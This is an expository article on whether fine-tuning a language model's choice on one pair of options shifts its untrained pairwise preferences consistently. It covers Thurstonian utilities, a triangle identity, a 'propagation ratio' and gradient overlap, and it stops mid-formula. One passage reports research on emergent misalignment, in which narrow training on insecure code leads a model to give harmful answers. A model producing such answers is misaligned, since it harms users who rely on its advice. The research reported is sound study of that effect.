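# Does fine-tuning some of a language model's preferences change its untrained preferences consistently?

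## Pairwise choices, fitted utilities and the question at issue

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks trained to continue text. Researchers often study what a model favours by asking it to choose between two options. An option can be any outcome, task or asset that can be described in a line of text. When researchers write that the model "prefers" one option, they usually mean only that it picks that option more often than the other.

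Suppose a language model prefers a kayak to a pet parrot, and a researcher fine-tunes it on that one question until it picks the parrot. Does its untrained choice between the parrot and a coffee mug also change, and by as much as its new answer about the kayak implies?

The shared-scale hypothesis holds that the model has one value per option and uses it in every comparison. Training the model to choose the parrot over the kayak then has to raise the parrot's value or lower the kayak's, and either change carries over to every other question in which that option appears. The separate-heuristics hypothesis holds that the model's choices come from rules tied to particular pairs or kinds of question, such as "take the vehicle over the animal", with no common value behind them. Training can then overwrite one rule without changing the choice between the parrot and the mug. In this example, kayak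 against parrot is the trained pair, and parrot against mug is a linked pair, meaning an untrained pair that contains exactly one of the two trained options.

### How researchers elicit choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out the protocol that much later work follows. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and presented them in pairs to 23 models. They labelled one description Option A and the other Option B, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". Psychologists and economists call this format forced choice, because it doesn't allow the answer that the two options are equally good.

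A language model draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so it may answer the same question differently next time, and a single answer carries little information. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked each question ten times with the two descriptions in one order and ten times with the order swapped. They used the share of the 20 answers that favoured an option as its choice probability. If the model chooses the kayak 17 times, for example, the kayak's choice probability is 0.85.

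Five hundred options make 124,750 pairs. Because each question was asked 20 times, the team used only 8,965 pairs, roughly 7% of the total. It began with a random set, fitted provisional values, and then kept adding pairs whose options had nearly equal values and few comparisons so far, since those pairs are the most informative about the ordering.

The answer format can affect the result. *Utility Engineering* reports that models value lives in some countries above lives in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested a similar question on two rating scales, one with a neutral midpoint and one without. A hierarchy of countries appeared on the scale without a midpoint, but the scores were more uniform when the model could answer that it valued the lives equally. Some preferences recorded in forced choices may therefore be weak leanings that the model would not express if it had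 another way to answer.

### From choices to numbers

To turn the choice probabilities into one number per option, Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who published his "law of comparative judgment" in 1927. The model treats the utility of an option x as a random quantity with a normal distribution, mean μx and variance σx². Each comparison works as if the chooser drew one utility for x and another, independently, for y, and took the option with the higher draw. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The probability that the difference comes out above zero is therefore

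P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution: it converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. As an illustration, give the kayak a mean of 1, the parrot a mean of 0 and both a variance of 1. The formula predicts that the kayak wins 76% of the time. With a gap of 2 it wins 92% of the time.

The means are the fitted utilities. Adding the same amount to all of them changes no prediction, so only the differences between them are meaningful. The predicted probability of choosing x over y exceeds one half exactly when μx exceeds μy, so the formula can never predict a cycle in which x usually beats y, y usually beats z, and z usually beats x.

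Fitting adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones. With 500 options, the model has 1,000 of these parameters. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) simplifies the model by fixing every σ at 1, and uses maximum likelihood to choose the means that make the observed answers most probable. Many papers instead use the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same structure but replaces Φ with a logistic curve.

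A model with 1,000 parameters can fit many choices by chance, so researchers test it on pairs that they kept out of the fit. Accuracy is the share of these held-out pairs for which the fitted utilities correctly predict the language model's majority answer. Mazeika and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.0% for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% when they fitted the same kind of model to a simulated chooser that answers at random. Accuracy rose with the language model's general capability, and for the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

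The result has held up on newer systems. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven models and found a mean held-out accuracy of 94.4%, with no combination of model and topic below 88.9%. Three of their four topics consist of numbers of lives saved, sorted by religion, nationality or animal species, and a crude rule could predict many of those answers. Mean accuracy was lowest on the fourth topic, policy proposals, but still high at 92.1%.

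Accuracy of this kind ignores how strong the predicted preference is, so predictions of 51% and 99% both count as correct if the favoured option wins. A "held-out" pair is one that was not used to fit the utilities. Fitting them doesn't change the language model's weights, and both options in a held-out pair usually appear in other pairs that were used in the fit. An untrained pair, by contrast, is one that the researcher left out when fine-tuning the language model itself.

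### Answers that depend on position

Sometimes a model's answer depends on an option's label rather than its content, which researchers call an order effect. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned towards "B" when it had no firm preference.

Averaging over both orders turns such a habit into a tie. If the model always answers "A", it picks the money all ten times when the money comes first and never when it comes second. That is 10 times out of 20, a probability of 0.5, which the Thurstonian model represents by giving the two options equal means. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is the right reading, because always picking "A" is how an indifferent model answers when the format forces a choice. As evidence, they report that GPT-4o's answers depended on the content again when they raised the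 sum to $10,000 or lowered it to $1,000, and that across a wide range of models, fitted utilities predicted held-out choices much better after averaging than before.

The evidence is decent, though it doesn't show that every tie is real indifference. A strong habit of choosing by position can also hide a preference, since a chooser that always takes the first item scores 0.5 on every question. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed choices between product descriptions and found that position decided 72% of the items when Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, judged descriptions it had written itself. On the items where it chose the same text in both orders, it favoured the model-written text 83% of the time. Over all items, the figure was 63%. That figure understates the preference unless the model was indifferent about the items that position decided, and the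 averages alone can't show whether it was.

Averaging can also produce a ranking that none of the underlying answers contain. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using six blocks of vignettes and both presentation orders. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. After averaging, four of the five models showed a clean ranking, but for three of those four it matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Order effects explain only part of this, because the researchers also averaged over vignettes of different severity. Still, comparisons of averaged choices before and after fine-tuning should also examine each order separately, because a change in the habit of answering "A" could otherwise be mistaken for a change in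 value.

### What a good fit leaves open

Two machines could choose among the 500 options in different ways. The first stores a number for each option and compares the two numbers when asked about a pair. The second stores a table of 124,750 separate answers copied from the first. Because their answers are identical, a Thurstonian model fits both equally well, and asking more questions can't distinguish them. They would respond differently to a change in the answer about the kayak and the parrot. Only one entry in the table would change, but the first machine would need a new number for at least one of the two options, which would also change the odds in the 498 other pairs containing that option.

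A language model is unlikely to be either machine, but the example shows why researchers can't use high held-out accuracy to decide between the hypotheses. The fitted utilities summarise the choices of an unchanged model. To learn what produces those choices, a researcher has to change something in the model and see which other choices change.

Some evidence from unchanged models favours a shared scale. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them or replaced the letters labelling the options, and GPT-4o's fitted utilities stayed strongly correlated. This is evidence against rules that depend on exact wording. The same team also trained linear probes, simple functions that read a quantity off a network's internal activity. In larger models, the probes recovered utilities that predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted ones. The information is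 therefore present inside the network, but the network may not use it to choose.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, note philosophers' old complaint that a utility function can always be fitted to a fixed set of choices, so the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of the statements from *Utility Engineering*, wrote seven versions of each in increasing order of attractiveness, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model with one value per option should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, models picked the better of two versions 97.3% of the time when they saw them side by side. But when the versions were compared with a fixed alternative, the rate at which models chose them rose without a dip across all seven in only 59.5%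 of cases. This criterion is strict because one small reversal fails the whole series, and the overall trend was usually upward. Still, if one value per option governed every comparison, there should have been fewer reversals.

Other possibilities lie between the two hypotheses. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) suggests that a model may contain several consistent rankings and switch between them from answer to answer. In most of the paper's comparisons, a mixture of rankings predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking. The paper also reports that a single ranking with random noise fails its statistical test in nearly all cases. That test assumes the same noise distribution for every option, while the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* lets the variance differ between options, so the result doesn't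 automatically apply to the Thurstonian model. But unequal variances can't explain a true cycle, and the paper reports at least one. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete.

A shared scale for choices would be narrower than a set of goals, because a model could use one value per option whenever it answers "A" or "B" and ignore those values when it writes. Zhou and Ackerman promised models that a sponsor would fund an outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome to the work done for a low-utility one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, whereas work done under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons.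 The question of whether fine-tuning changes untrained preferences consistently concerns only the choices.

### Two ways to retrain a choice

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a relatively small set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the researcher supplies the wanted answer to each prompt, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to make that answer more probable. The target can also be a probability. If the model should choose the first option, A, over the second, B, with probability p, the training minimises the loss −p log P("A") − (1 − p) log P("B"). Mazeika and colleagues used this loss to move a small model's choices towards those of a simulated citizen assembly.

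Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked as better and the other as worse. It raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, and measures this change against a frozen copy of the original model, which discourages the trained model from drifting far from the original. In the kayak and parrot example, the two replies are the two letters.

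In their basic forms, both methods have an objective that includes the choice between the kayak and the parrot but not the choice between the parrot and the mug. But the same weights produce both choices, so training on the first can also change the second.

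## What a shared scale and separate heuristics predict for untrained pairs

Training on the kayak and the parrot could change other choices under either hypothesis, but a shared scale allows far fewer patterns of change. A set of n options contains n(n−1)/2 pairs. If the model has one value per option, only n−1 differences between those values can vary independently. With 500 options, 499 differences determine the choices in all 124,750 pairs, whereas under separate rules each choice could change without affecting the others.

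### The triangle identity

The restriction is easiest to write in z-gaps. To get a z-gap, put a choice probability through the inverse of Φ, the curve in the Thurstonian formula. Write z(B,A) for the z-gap of B over A. It is positive when the model chooses B more than half the time and zero at exactly half, and swapping the two letters only flips its sign. If all options have the same standard deviation σ, the z-gap is just a scaled difference between two means:

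z(B,A) = (μB − μA)/(σ√2).

Now bring in any third option, C, and compare how B and A fare against it:

z(B,C) − z(A,C) = [(μB − μC) − (μA − μC)]/(σ√2) = (μB − μA)/(σ√2) = z(B,A).

The mean of C cancels out. A researcher can therefore calculate how strongly the model should prefer B to A without asking about that pair, and should get the same result with any other option in place of C. The equation is called the triangle identity because it relates the three pairs in a set of three options, like the sides of a triangle. In the Bradley–Terry model, it holds for log-odds instead of z-gaps.

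In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov (2024) describe the general version for comparisons with numerical results. They build on earlier proofs that if the gaps around every triangle sum to zero, so that z(A,B) + z(B,C) + z(C,A) = 0, then one score per item reproduces every gap. The derivation above shows the converse, that scores imply the identity. So with equal noise, the gaps fit one scale if and only if they obey the identity for every triangle. Singh and Davidov split any set of gaps into a part that such scores explain and a remainder that they call cyclic. For 500 options, the cyclic part has 124,251 dimensions and the part explained by scores has 499.

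Preferences can have a cyclic part without forming a cycle. Adding two of Singh and Davidov's example components, for instance, gives three items in which the first beats the second by 2, the second beats the third by 2, and the first beats the third by 1. This ranking is transitive, but the identity requires the last gap to be 4. The rarity of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found in large models is therefore weak evidence that the identity holds in them.

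### The propagation ratio

If the identity holds both before and after fine-tuning, it also holds for the changes. Writing Δ for "after minus before",

Δz(B,C) − Δz(A,C) = Δz(B,A).

On the right is the shift on the trained pair. On the left are the shifts on two linked pairs. Dividing one side by the other gives the propagation ratio for the third option C:

R(C) = [Δz(B,C) − Δz(A,C)] / Δz(B,A).

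The ratio is 1 for every C under a pure shared scale and 0 under a purely local change, in which the model learns only a new answer about A and B. The ratio isn't an established statistic, but it follows from the identity.

The calculation needs both linked pairs. Suppose training lowers the value of the kayak and leaves the parrot's value unchanged. The choice between the parrot and the coffee mug then doesn't change, and a researcher who looked only at that pair would wrongly conclude that the model has no shared scale. The researcher could avoid this mistake by also looking at the kayak's losses against the mug.

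The z-gaps also have to come from measured choices, not from utilities refitted after training. Fitted utilities with equal variances obey the identity by construction, so a ratio calculated from them would equal 1 even if only one answer had changed.

### Four options, worked through

To illustrate with invented numbers, let σ be 1 and let four options have these values: a kayak (A) 1.0, a coffee mug (C) 0.5, a pet parrot (B) 0, and a goldfish (D) −0.5. The model chooses the parrot over the kayak with probability 0.24. Training raises this to 0.76, which moves the z-gap from −0.707 to 0.707, a shift of 1.414. The parrot's value therefore has to rise by 2 relative to the kayak's.

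One of many ways to do that is to raise the parrot from 0 to 2. Another is to lower the kayak from 1 to 0 and raise the parrot from 0 to 1. The table shows the choice probabilities after each of these changes and, for comparison, after a purely local change.

| Choice | Before training | Only the parrot rises | Kayak falls, parrot rises equally | Purely local change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot over kayak (trained) | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
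| Parrot over mug (linked) | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Kayak over mug (linked) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Parrot over goldfish (linked) | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Kayak over goldfish (linked) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Mug over goldfish (disjoint) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

If only the parrot rises, its z-gap over the mug grows by 1.414 and the kayak's doesn't change. If the parrot and kayak share the change equally, the parrot gains 0.707 against the mug and the kayak loses 0.707. In both cases, the difference between their gaps over the mug shifts by 1.414, and the ratio is 1. The same holds if the goldfish replaces the mug.

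The training target doesn't determine the split, because it fixes only the difference between the two new values. Both values could rise, or both could fall, and still meet the target. Philosophers who study preference change face a similar gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes models that take an outside influence as given and treat the rest of the change as an accommodation to it. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff compares two formal models of how an agent revises a preference order to keep it consistent when some preferences change. Consistency alone doesn't pick out one revision, so such a model needs a further principle, such as changing as little as possible. In the example, the equal split is the smallest change as measured by the sum of squared changes, but fine-tuning isn't guaranteed to produce it.

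The table also shows why raw probabilities are a poor measure of spread. When only the parrot rises, it gains about 50 percentage points against the mug but only 32 against the goldfish, because it was already ahead of the goldfish and had less room to gain. Measured in z-gaps, both shifts are 1.414.

In the last column, the local change has created a cycle because the mug lay between the two trained options: the parrot beats the kayak, the kayak beats the mug, and the mug beats the parrot. The goldfish lay below both trained options, so it produces no cycle, and the inconsistency shows only in the size of the gaps. After the local change, the identity implies that the parrot should beat the goldfish 96% of the time, given how often the kayak beats the goldfish, but the parrot still wins only 64%.

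### Inferring a preference through a third option

Economists use the same reasoning to predict choices that they haven't observed. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) states the conditions under which it works. Suppose nobody has recorded a choice between x and y, but x is chosen over a third option z more often than y is chosen over z. If the random part of the utility difference has the same distribution in every comparison, then x must have a higher utility than y. Economists call models with this property Fechnerian.

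The inference doesn't depend on the normal curve, so it gives a simpler test than the propagation ratio. If fine-tuning has made the model prefer the parrot to the kayak, the parrot should now do better than the kayak against every third option. It does in both shared-scale columns of the table. Against the mug, the parrot scores 0.86 and the kayak 0.64 if only the parrot rises, and they score 0.64 and 0.36 if the two options share the change. After the local change, the kayak still does better against both the mug and the goldfish.

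Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also consider weaker assumptions. If the noise is symmetric but its spread varies from pair to pair, the option chosen more than half the time in a direct comparison still has the higher utility. But comparing how often x and y are each chosen over z may no longer show which of the two has the higher utility. If the noise can take any shape, choice probabilities provide no information about utility. In their example, a person's attitude to risk fluctuates. On 60% of occasions she prefers a sure payment of 1 to a 1-in-20 chance of 20, but the gamble has the higher average utility because she likes it a great deal on the other occasions.

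Their remedy is to record response times, since people tend to decide faster when two options differ more in value. This method doesn't carry over easily to language models, because a model that replies with a single letter does about the same amount of computation for an easy choice as for a hard one.

### Noise that differs between comparisons

Equal noise is a strong assumption for options as varied as a kayak and a fall in global poverty, and Mazeika and colleagues' formula gives each option its own variance. When these variances differ, the triangle identity fails even for a model with a perfect shared scale. Suppose both trained options have a variance of 1, the third has a variance of 7, and training changes only the means. The difference in means is divided by √2 to get the trained pair's z-gap, and by √8 to get each linked pair's. The ratio is then √2/√8, or 0.5, although every choice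 comes from one scale. If the third option had no noise, the ratio would be 1.41. A researcher who has estimated the variances can calculate the expected ratio for each third option instead of assuming 1.

Noise can also depend on which two options are compared. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) recounts an experiment by Tversky and Russo, who asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked the larger one 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when the shapes differed more. They split evenly between the two rectangles of equal area. Every comparison was about area, but the identity still fails because it requires the larger rectangle's two z-gaps to be equal, and they are about 1.04 and 0.44.

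Similar effects are likely among outcomes described in text. In an example that He and Natenzon attribute to L. J. Savage, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. Adding a bell to the bicycle makes it clearly better than the plain one, but the child still can't decide between it and the pony. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar's results for language models look somewhat like this. The models' choices between two versions of one outcome were nearly certain, but the probability of choosing a version over a fixed alternative rose much less regularly from one version to the next. Training on two similar options and testing them against a very different third can therefore give a propagation ratio well below 1, even without any local rule.

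Uneven noise can even make an inference through a third option predict the wrong preference. He and Natenzon cite data on female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls. The frogs chose call B over call A in 63% of trials, yet they chose A over a third call, C, in 84% of trials and B over C in only 69%. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if one option beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third at least as often as the larger of those two rates. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that the standard Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models satisfy this condition. He and Natenzon show that a Thurstonian model with unequal variances guarantees only a moderate version, in which the smaller of the two rates is the minimum. The frogs' choices meet the moderate version, since they chose B over C in 69% of trials, more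 than the 63% for B over A.

None of this changes the order of the options. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) compares three classes of models, ranging from those in which only the two utilities matter to those in which each pair has its own level of difficulty. In every class, the option with the higher utility is chosen at least half the time. The choices therefore satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, a minimal condition that rules out strict cycles.

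Even without assuming equal noise, the order of the options on the shared scale predicts how linked pairs change. Suppose the model preferred the kayak to the mug and the mug to the parrot before training, and now prefers the parrot to the kayak. At least one of the first two preferences must disappear, or the three options would form a cycle. The same applies to every option that lay between the trained two. Which preference changes depends on how the shift is split between the kayak and the parrot. This test is cruder than the propagation ratio, because it ignores the size of the shifts and works only for options in between, but a failure is much harder to attribute to uneven noise.

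### When the weight of an attribute changes

In the examples so far, only the value of the kayak or the parrot changed. But values may depend on attributes that many options share. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Where do preferences come from?*, propose that preferences depend on certain "motivationally salient" properties of the options, and that they change when new properties become salient or old ones stop being salient. *A model of non-informational preference change* treats options as points in a space with many dimensions, only some of which matter to the agent at a given time. A natural extension gives each attribute a weight and defines an option's value as the weighted sum of its attributes.

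Training can then change a weight. In the four-option example, suppose the model comes to prefer the parrot because it now values animals 2 points more. The parrot rises from 0 to 2, as before, but the goldfish also rises, from −0.5 to 1.5. The probability of choosing the mug over the goldfish falls from 0.76 to 0.24, although neither option appeared in training. The probability of choosing the parrot over the goldfish, a linked pair, stays at 0.64 because both animals gained the same amount.

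This result is consistent with a shared scale, because the new choices all fit one set of values and the propagation ratio is 1 with either the mug or the goldfish as the third option. A researcher who expected linked pairs to move and disjoint pairs to stay put would wrongly take both kinds of pair as evidence against a shared scale. Movement in disjoint pairs counts against a shared scale only if the new choices no longer fit one set of values. It isn't evidence for a shared scale either, since training can also move disjoint pairs by weakening the model's preferences generally or changing the persona it adopts.

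Changing one option's value differs only in degree from changing an attribute's value. A change to an attribute that only the parrot has would affect the parrot alone, while a change to one that half the options have would shift preferences in about half the disjoint pairs. Some philosophers doubt that overall preferences come from weighing attributes. On a view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often form an overall preference first and then construct preferences about particular aspects to rationalise it. This matters less than it might seem for predictions about untrained pairs, because the identity applies to the options' values however those values arise.

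Separate heuristics can also spread a trained change to untrained pairs. Suppose the model has no values but follows a rule about vehicles and animals, and training on the kayak and the parrot reverses that rule. Every choice between a vehicle and an animal would then change, including choices that involve neither trained option, such as a bicycle against a hamster. The kayak would lose 1.414 against the goldfish, the same as against the parrot, and the choice between the parrot and the goldfish would not change. With the goldfish as the third option, the propagation ratio is therefore 1, as it is under a shared scale.

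With the mug as the third option, the ratio is 0. The mug is neither a vehicle nor an animal, so the rule doesn't apply to it and neither of its linked pairs changes. Averaging over the goldfish and the mug would give 0.5, which could be mistaken for a partial shared scale. A shared scale with equal noise gives a ratio of 1 for every kind of third option, and this prediction separates the hypotheses.

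### Mixtures

A model may use both a shared scale and separate rules. Suppose that in the four-option example, training raises the parrot's value by 1.2 instead of 2, and a special rule for the kayak and the parrot produces the rest of the shift. The probability of choosing the parrot over the kayak still reaches 0.76. But the probability of choosing the parrot over the mug rises from 0.36 to 0.69, instead of the 0.86 that a shared scale alone would produce. The ratio is 0.6, which in this simple case is the share of the trained shift that came from the shared scale.

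Intermediate ratios are harder to interpret if the model switches between several complete rankings, as Chawla, Thompson and Young's work suggests it may. Si shows that averaging over rankings can be misleading. For example, a model might use three rankings equally often: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Each ranking is consistent, but the pooled choices form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three.

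In a snack food experiment by Clithero, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% and KitKat over fruit snacks 61%. Si reproduces these figures with four fixed rankings, held by 58%, 23%, 16% and 3% of the population. Three of the rankings, held by 97% of the population, place the fruit snacks either above or below both chocolates.

If a language model drew one of these four rankings for each answer, and training swapped the two chocolates in all four, M&M's would beat KitKat 84% of the time instead of 16%, a z-shift of about 1.99. But against fruit snacks, M&M's would rise only from 58% to 61% and KitKat would fall from 61% to 58%, giving a propagation ratio of about 0.08. Although every ranking would have changed consistently, the result would look almost exactly like the effect of a local rule.

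A low ratio is therefore stronger evidence for separate heuristics if the researcher can rule out a mixture of rankings, which some patterns of choice help to do. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time, then according to Si the choices can't come from a mixture of consistent rankings with equal difficulty. They can come from a single ranking in which A and C are hard to compare. By contrast, a mixture explains the three-way cycle and difficulty doesn't. In the two human experiments that Si reanalysed, one on snacks and one on image similarity, differences between people explained the failures of strong transitivity better than differences in difficulty did. Both experiments pooled many people, so the result doesn't show which explanation fits a single language model.

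The table gives the predictions for each kind of pair, ignoring sampling error. In every row, the trained pair moves to its target.

| What produces the choices | Trained pair | Linked pairs | Disjoint pairs | Propagation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scale, equal noise; only the trained options' values change | Moves | The two shifts for each third option differ by the full trained shift | Stay put | 1 for every third option |
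| Shared scale, equal noise; an attribute's weight changes | Moves | The two shifts differ by the full trained shift, though one of the pairs may stay put | Move if the two options differ in the attribute; all choices still fit one scale | 1 for every third option |
| Shared scale, unequal noise or difficulty | Moves | Shifts vary in size; if the trained preference reverses, at least one linked preference changes for each option that lay between | Stay put, or move with an attribute; no cycles | Above or below 1, depending on the third option |
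| Separate heuristics; a rule for one pair changes | Moves | Stay put | Stay put | 0 |
| Separate heuristics; a rule for a kind of question changes | Moves | Move only where the rule applies | Move only where the rule applies | 1 for some third options, 0 for others |
| Mixture of a scale and rules, or of several rankings | Moves | Usually move by less than a single scale implies | Depend on what changes in the mixture | Usually between 0 and 1 |

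## How gradient updates on one pair reach other pairs

Training a model on the choice between the kayak and the parrot can also change its choice between the parrot and the mug. This depends on which weights the training changes and how much the untrained choice relies on them. For small weight changes, a single number measures how much training on one prompt affects the model's response to another.

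### From one prompt to another

Before a language model answers a forced choice between "A" and "B", it computes a number called a logit for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Let s be the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". If the model puts all its probability on those two letters, it answers "A" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so s is the log-odds of answering "A". The gradient of s, written ∇s, has one entry per model weight, which is the rate at which s changes as that weight increases.

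In supervised fine-tuning with target probability p, the loss changes with s at the rate P("A") − p. One step of gradient descent therefore adds η·[p − P("A")]·∇s(trained) to the weights, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. To find the effect on an untrained prompt, multiply the change in each weight by that weight's effect on the untrained prompt, and add up the products:

Δs(untrained) ≈ η · [p − P("A")] · [∇s(untrained) · ∇s(trained)].

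The middle bracket is the training error, and the last bracket is the gradient overlap of the two prompts. If the overlap is positive, the untrained score moves in the same direction as the trained one. If it is negative, the untrained score moves in the opposite direction, and if it is zero, the untrained score doesn't change. A prompt's overlap with itself is always positive, which is why training works. For example, if the trained prompt has an overlap of 30 with itself and 10 with the parrot–mug prompt, each step moves the parrot–mug score a third as far as it moves the trained score.

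This is the two-letter case of a formula from Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. For a model trained on prompt x_u and observed on prompt x_o, they write

Δ log π(y | x_o) = −η · A(x_o) · K(x_o, x_u) · G(x_u, y_u) + O(η²).

G is the training error, which for the usual loss is the model's current probabilities minus the target ones. K contains the overlaps between the gradients of the two prompts' logits. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, which depend on one another because probabilities must sum to one. The remainder shrinks with the square of the learning rate. Long replies complicate the formula because each token depends on the ones before it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) points out that the formula applies directly to the first token of a reply, and a forced choice has only that token.

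The formula describes one step, but fine-tuning takes many. To add up their effects, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one prompt on others stays fairly stable during training. They checked this assumption on a digit classifier and on language models. In the digit classifier, training on images of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for similar-looking images of a 9.

In their language-model tests, they fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts and tracked replies that the training never targeted. Paraphrases of a trained reply became slightly more likely at first, then less likely as the trained reply took up more of the probability. Random strings of words became less likely from the start. Both results fit the formula, but they concern different replies to the same question. They don't show how training on one question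 changes the choice between the same two letters on another.

A large overlap does not necessarily mean that two texts are similar in meaning. In these tests, replies written by ChatGPT strongly influenced one another however much their content differed, apparently because they shared a style. Forced-choice prompts have far more in common, since they share nearly every word and the same permitted answers. Two such prompts can therefore have a large overlap even if they have no option in common.

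DPO spreads changes through the same overlaps. Ren and Sutherland's version of the formula for DPO has an upward push on the preferred reply and a downward push on the rejected one. When both replies are single letters after the same prompt, the two pushes combine to raise the first letter's logit and lower the second's. The error term, however, shrinks only as the model separates the two letters more widely than the frozen reference copy does, and it includes no target probability. A researcher who uses DPO therefore can't choose the final probability in advance and has to measure the shift on the trained pair before comparing it with anything else.

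### A lower bound on spillover

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, study when fine-tuning on a few examples must change a model's behaviour elsewhere. They define spillover as half the average squared change in the model's output over a chosen set of evaluation inputs. For this report's question, those inputs could be all the linked pairs or all the disjoint ones.

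Their central quantity is tangent-space overlap, γ. The fine-tuning tangent space is the set of all directions of weight change that some combination of the fine-tuning examples' gradients can produce. For each direction, one can compute, to first order, the average squared change in the model's outputs on the evaluation inputs when the weights move one unit along it. The smallest of these values is γ². If γ is above zero, every direction available to the fine-tuning changes the outputs on at least some evaluation inputs.

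With the model's outputs on their ordinary scale, the theorem then states that

spillover ≥ c · (γ · r / σ)².

Here r is the size of the initial error on the fine-tuning examples, σ is the most that their outputs can change per unit of weight change, and c is a constant. The proof has two main steps. First, the weights have to move at least r/(2σ) to remove an error of size r. Second, a movement of that length changes the evaluation outputs by an amount roughly proportional to γ, because gradient descent with small movements stays close to the tangent space. A penalty on weight changes doesn't prevent this change, since the model can't fit the new examples without moving at least that far.

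The theorem requires that the fine-tuning examples be few compared with the number of weights, that the loss be the squared error, and that the parameters move so little that the gradients stay nearly constant. Forced-choice training normally uses cross-entropy instead of squared error. Awasthi and colleagues expect the argument to extend to other fine-tuning algorithms that meet their conditions, but they haven't proved it. Because γ comes from the worst direction, the bound weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows.

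The theorem bounds the size of the spread but not its direction, which is a more basic limitation for testing a shared scale. With a single trained prompt, the first-order version of spillover is half the average of (T × overlap ÷ self-overlap)², where T is the shift on the trained prompt. Squaring removes the sign. Suppose training shifts the z-gap of the parrot over the kayak by 1.414 and leaves the choice between the kayak and the mug unchanged. A shared scale then requires the parrot to gain 1.414 against the mug, which is a propagation ratio of 1. If the parrot loses 1.414 instead, the ratio is −1, which no scale allows, yet the spillover is the same. Large spillover is thus compatible with a consistent change, an inconsistent one or plain damage.

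In small experiments, Awasthi and colleagues trained linear models, two-layer networks and a network with a single attention layer on synthetic data from two populations. They then changed the labels of a few examples from one population and measured the effect on the other. After training on 32 examples, spillover averaged about 0.003 in the linear model and 0.006 in the attention network when the two populations' inputs shared no main directions, and about 0.16 and 0.15 when they shared all of them. Penalising weight changes made the weights move less, but spillover was still large when the overlap was large.

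Another experiment spread out the second population, which moved it further from the fine-tuning examples, and spillover grew. The paper cites this as evidence that distance between inputs doesn't explain spillover. That inference is valid but limited, because the experiment also increased the scale of the inputs, and in a linear model larger inputs produce larger output changes whatever the training did.

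Awasthi and colleagues say that the explanation still needs a detailed study in large language models. Related measurements in these models are mixed. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reports that an overlap score separated fine-tuning datasets that made a model more harmful from benign ones. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on insecure code leads to harmful answers on other subjects. It found only a weak link between the gradients for the code and those for the harmful answers. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, gradient similarity scored 0.604 in one fine-tuned model and 0.552 in the same model before fine-tuning. The lower score suggests that the original model's gradients are a poor basis for predicting how training will spread. Two questions that share a template and an option are much more alike than insecure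 code and harmful advice, so overlap may well predict better for them, but this is a guess.

### A toy model with shared values and pair-specific terms

Gradient overlap can be worked out exactly in a model simple enough to write down. Let the score of option x over option y be

s(x,y) = u(x) − u(y) + w(x,y),

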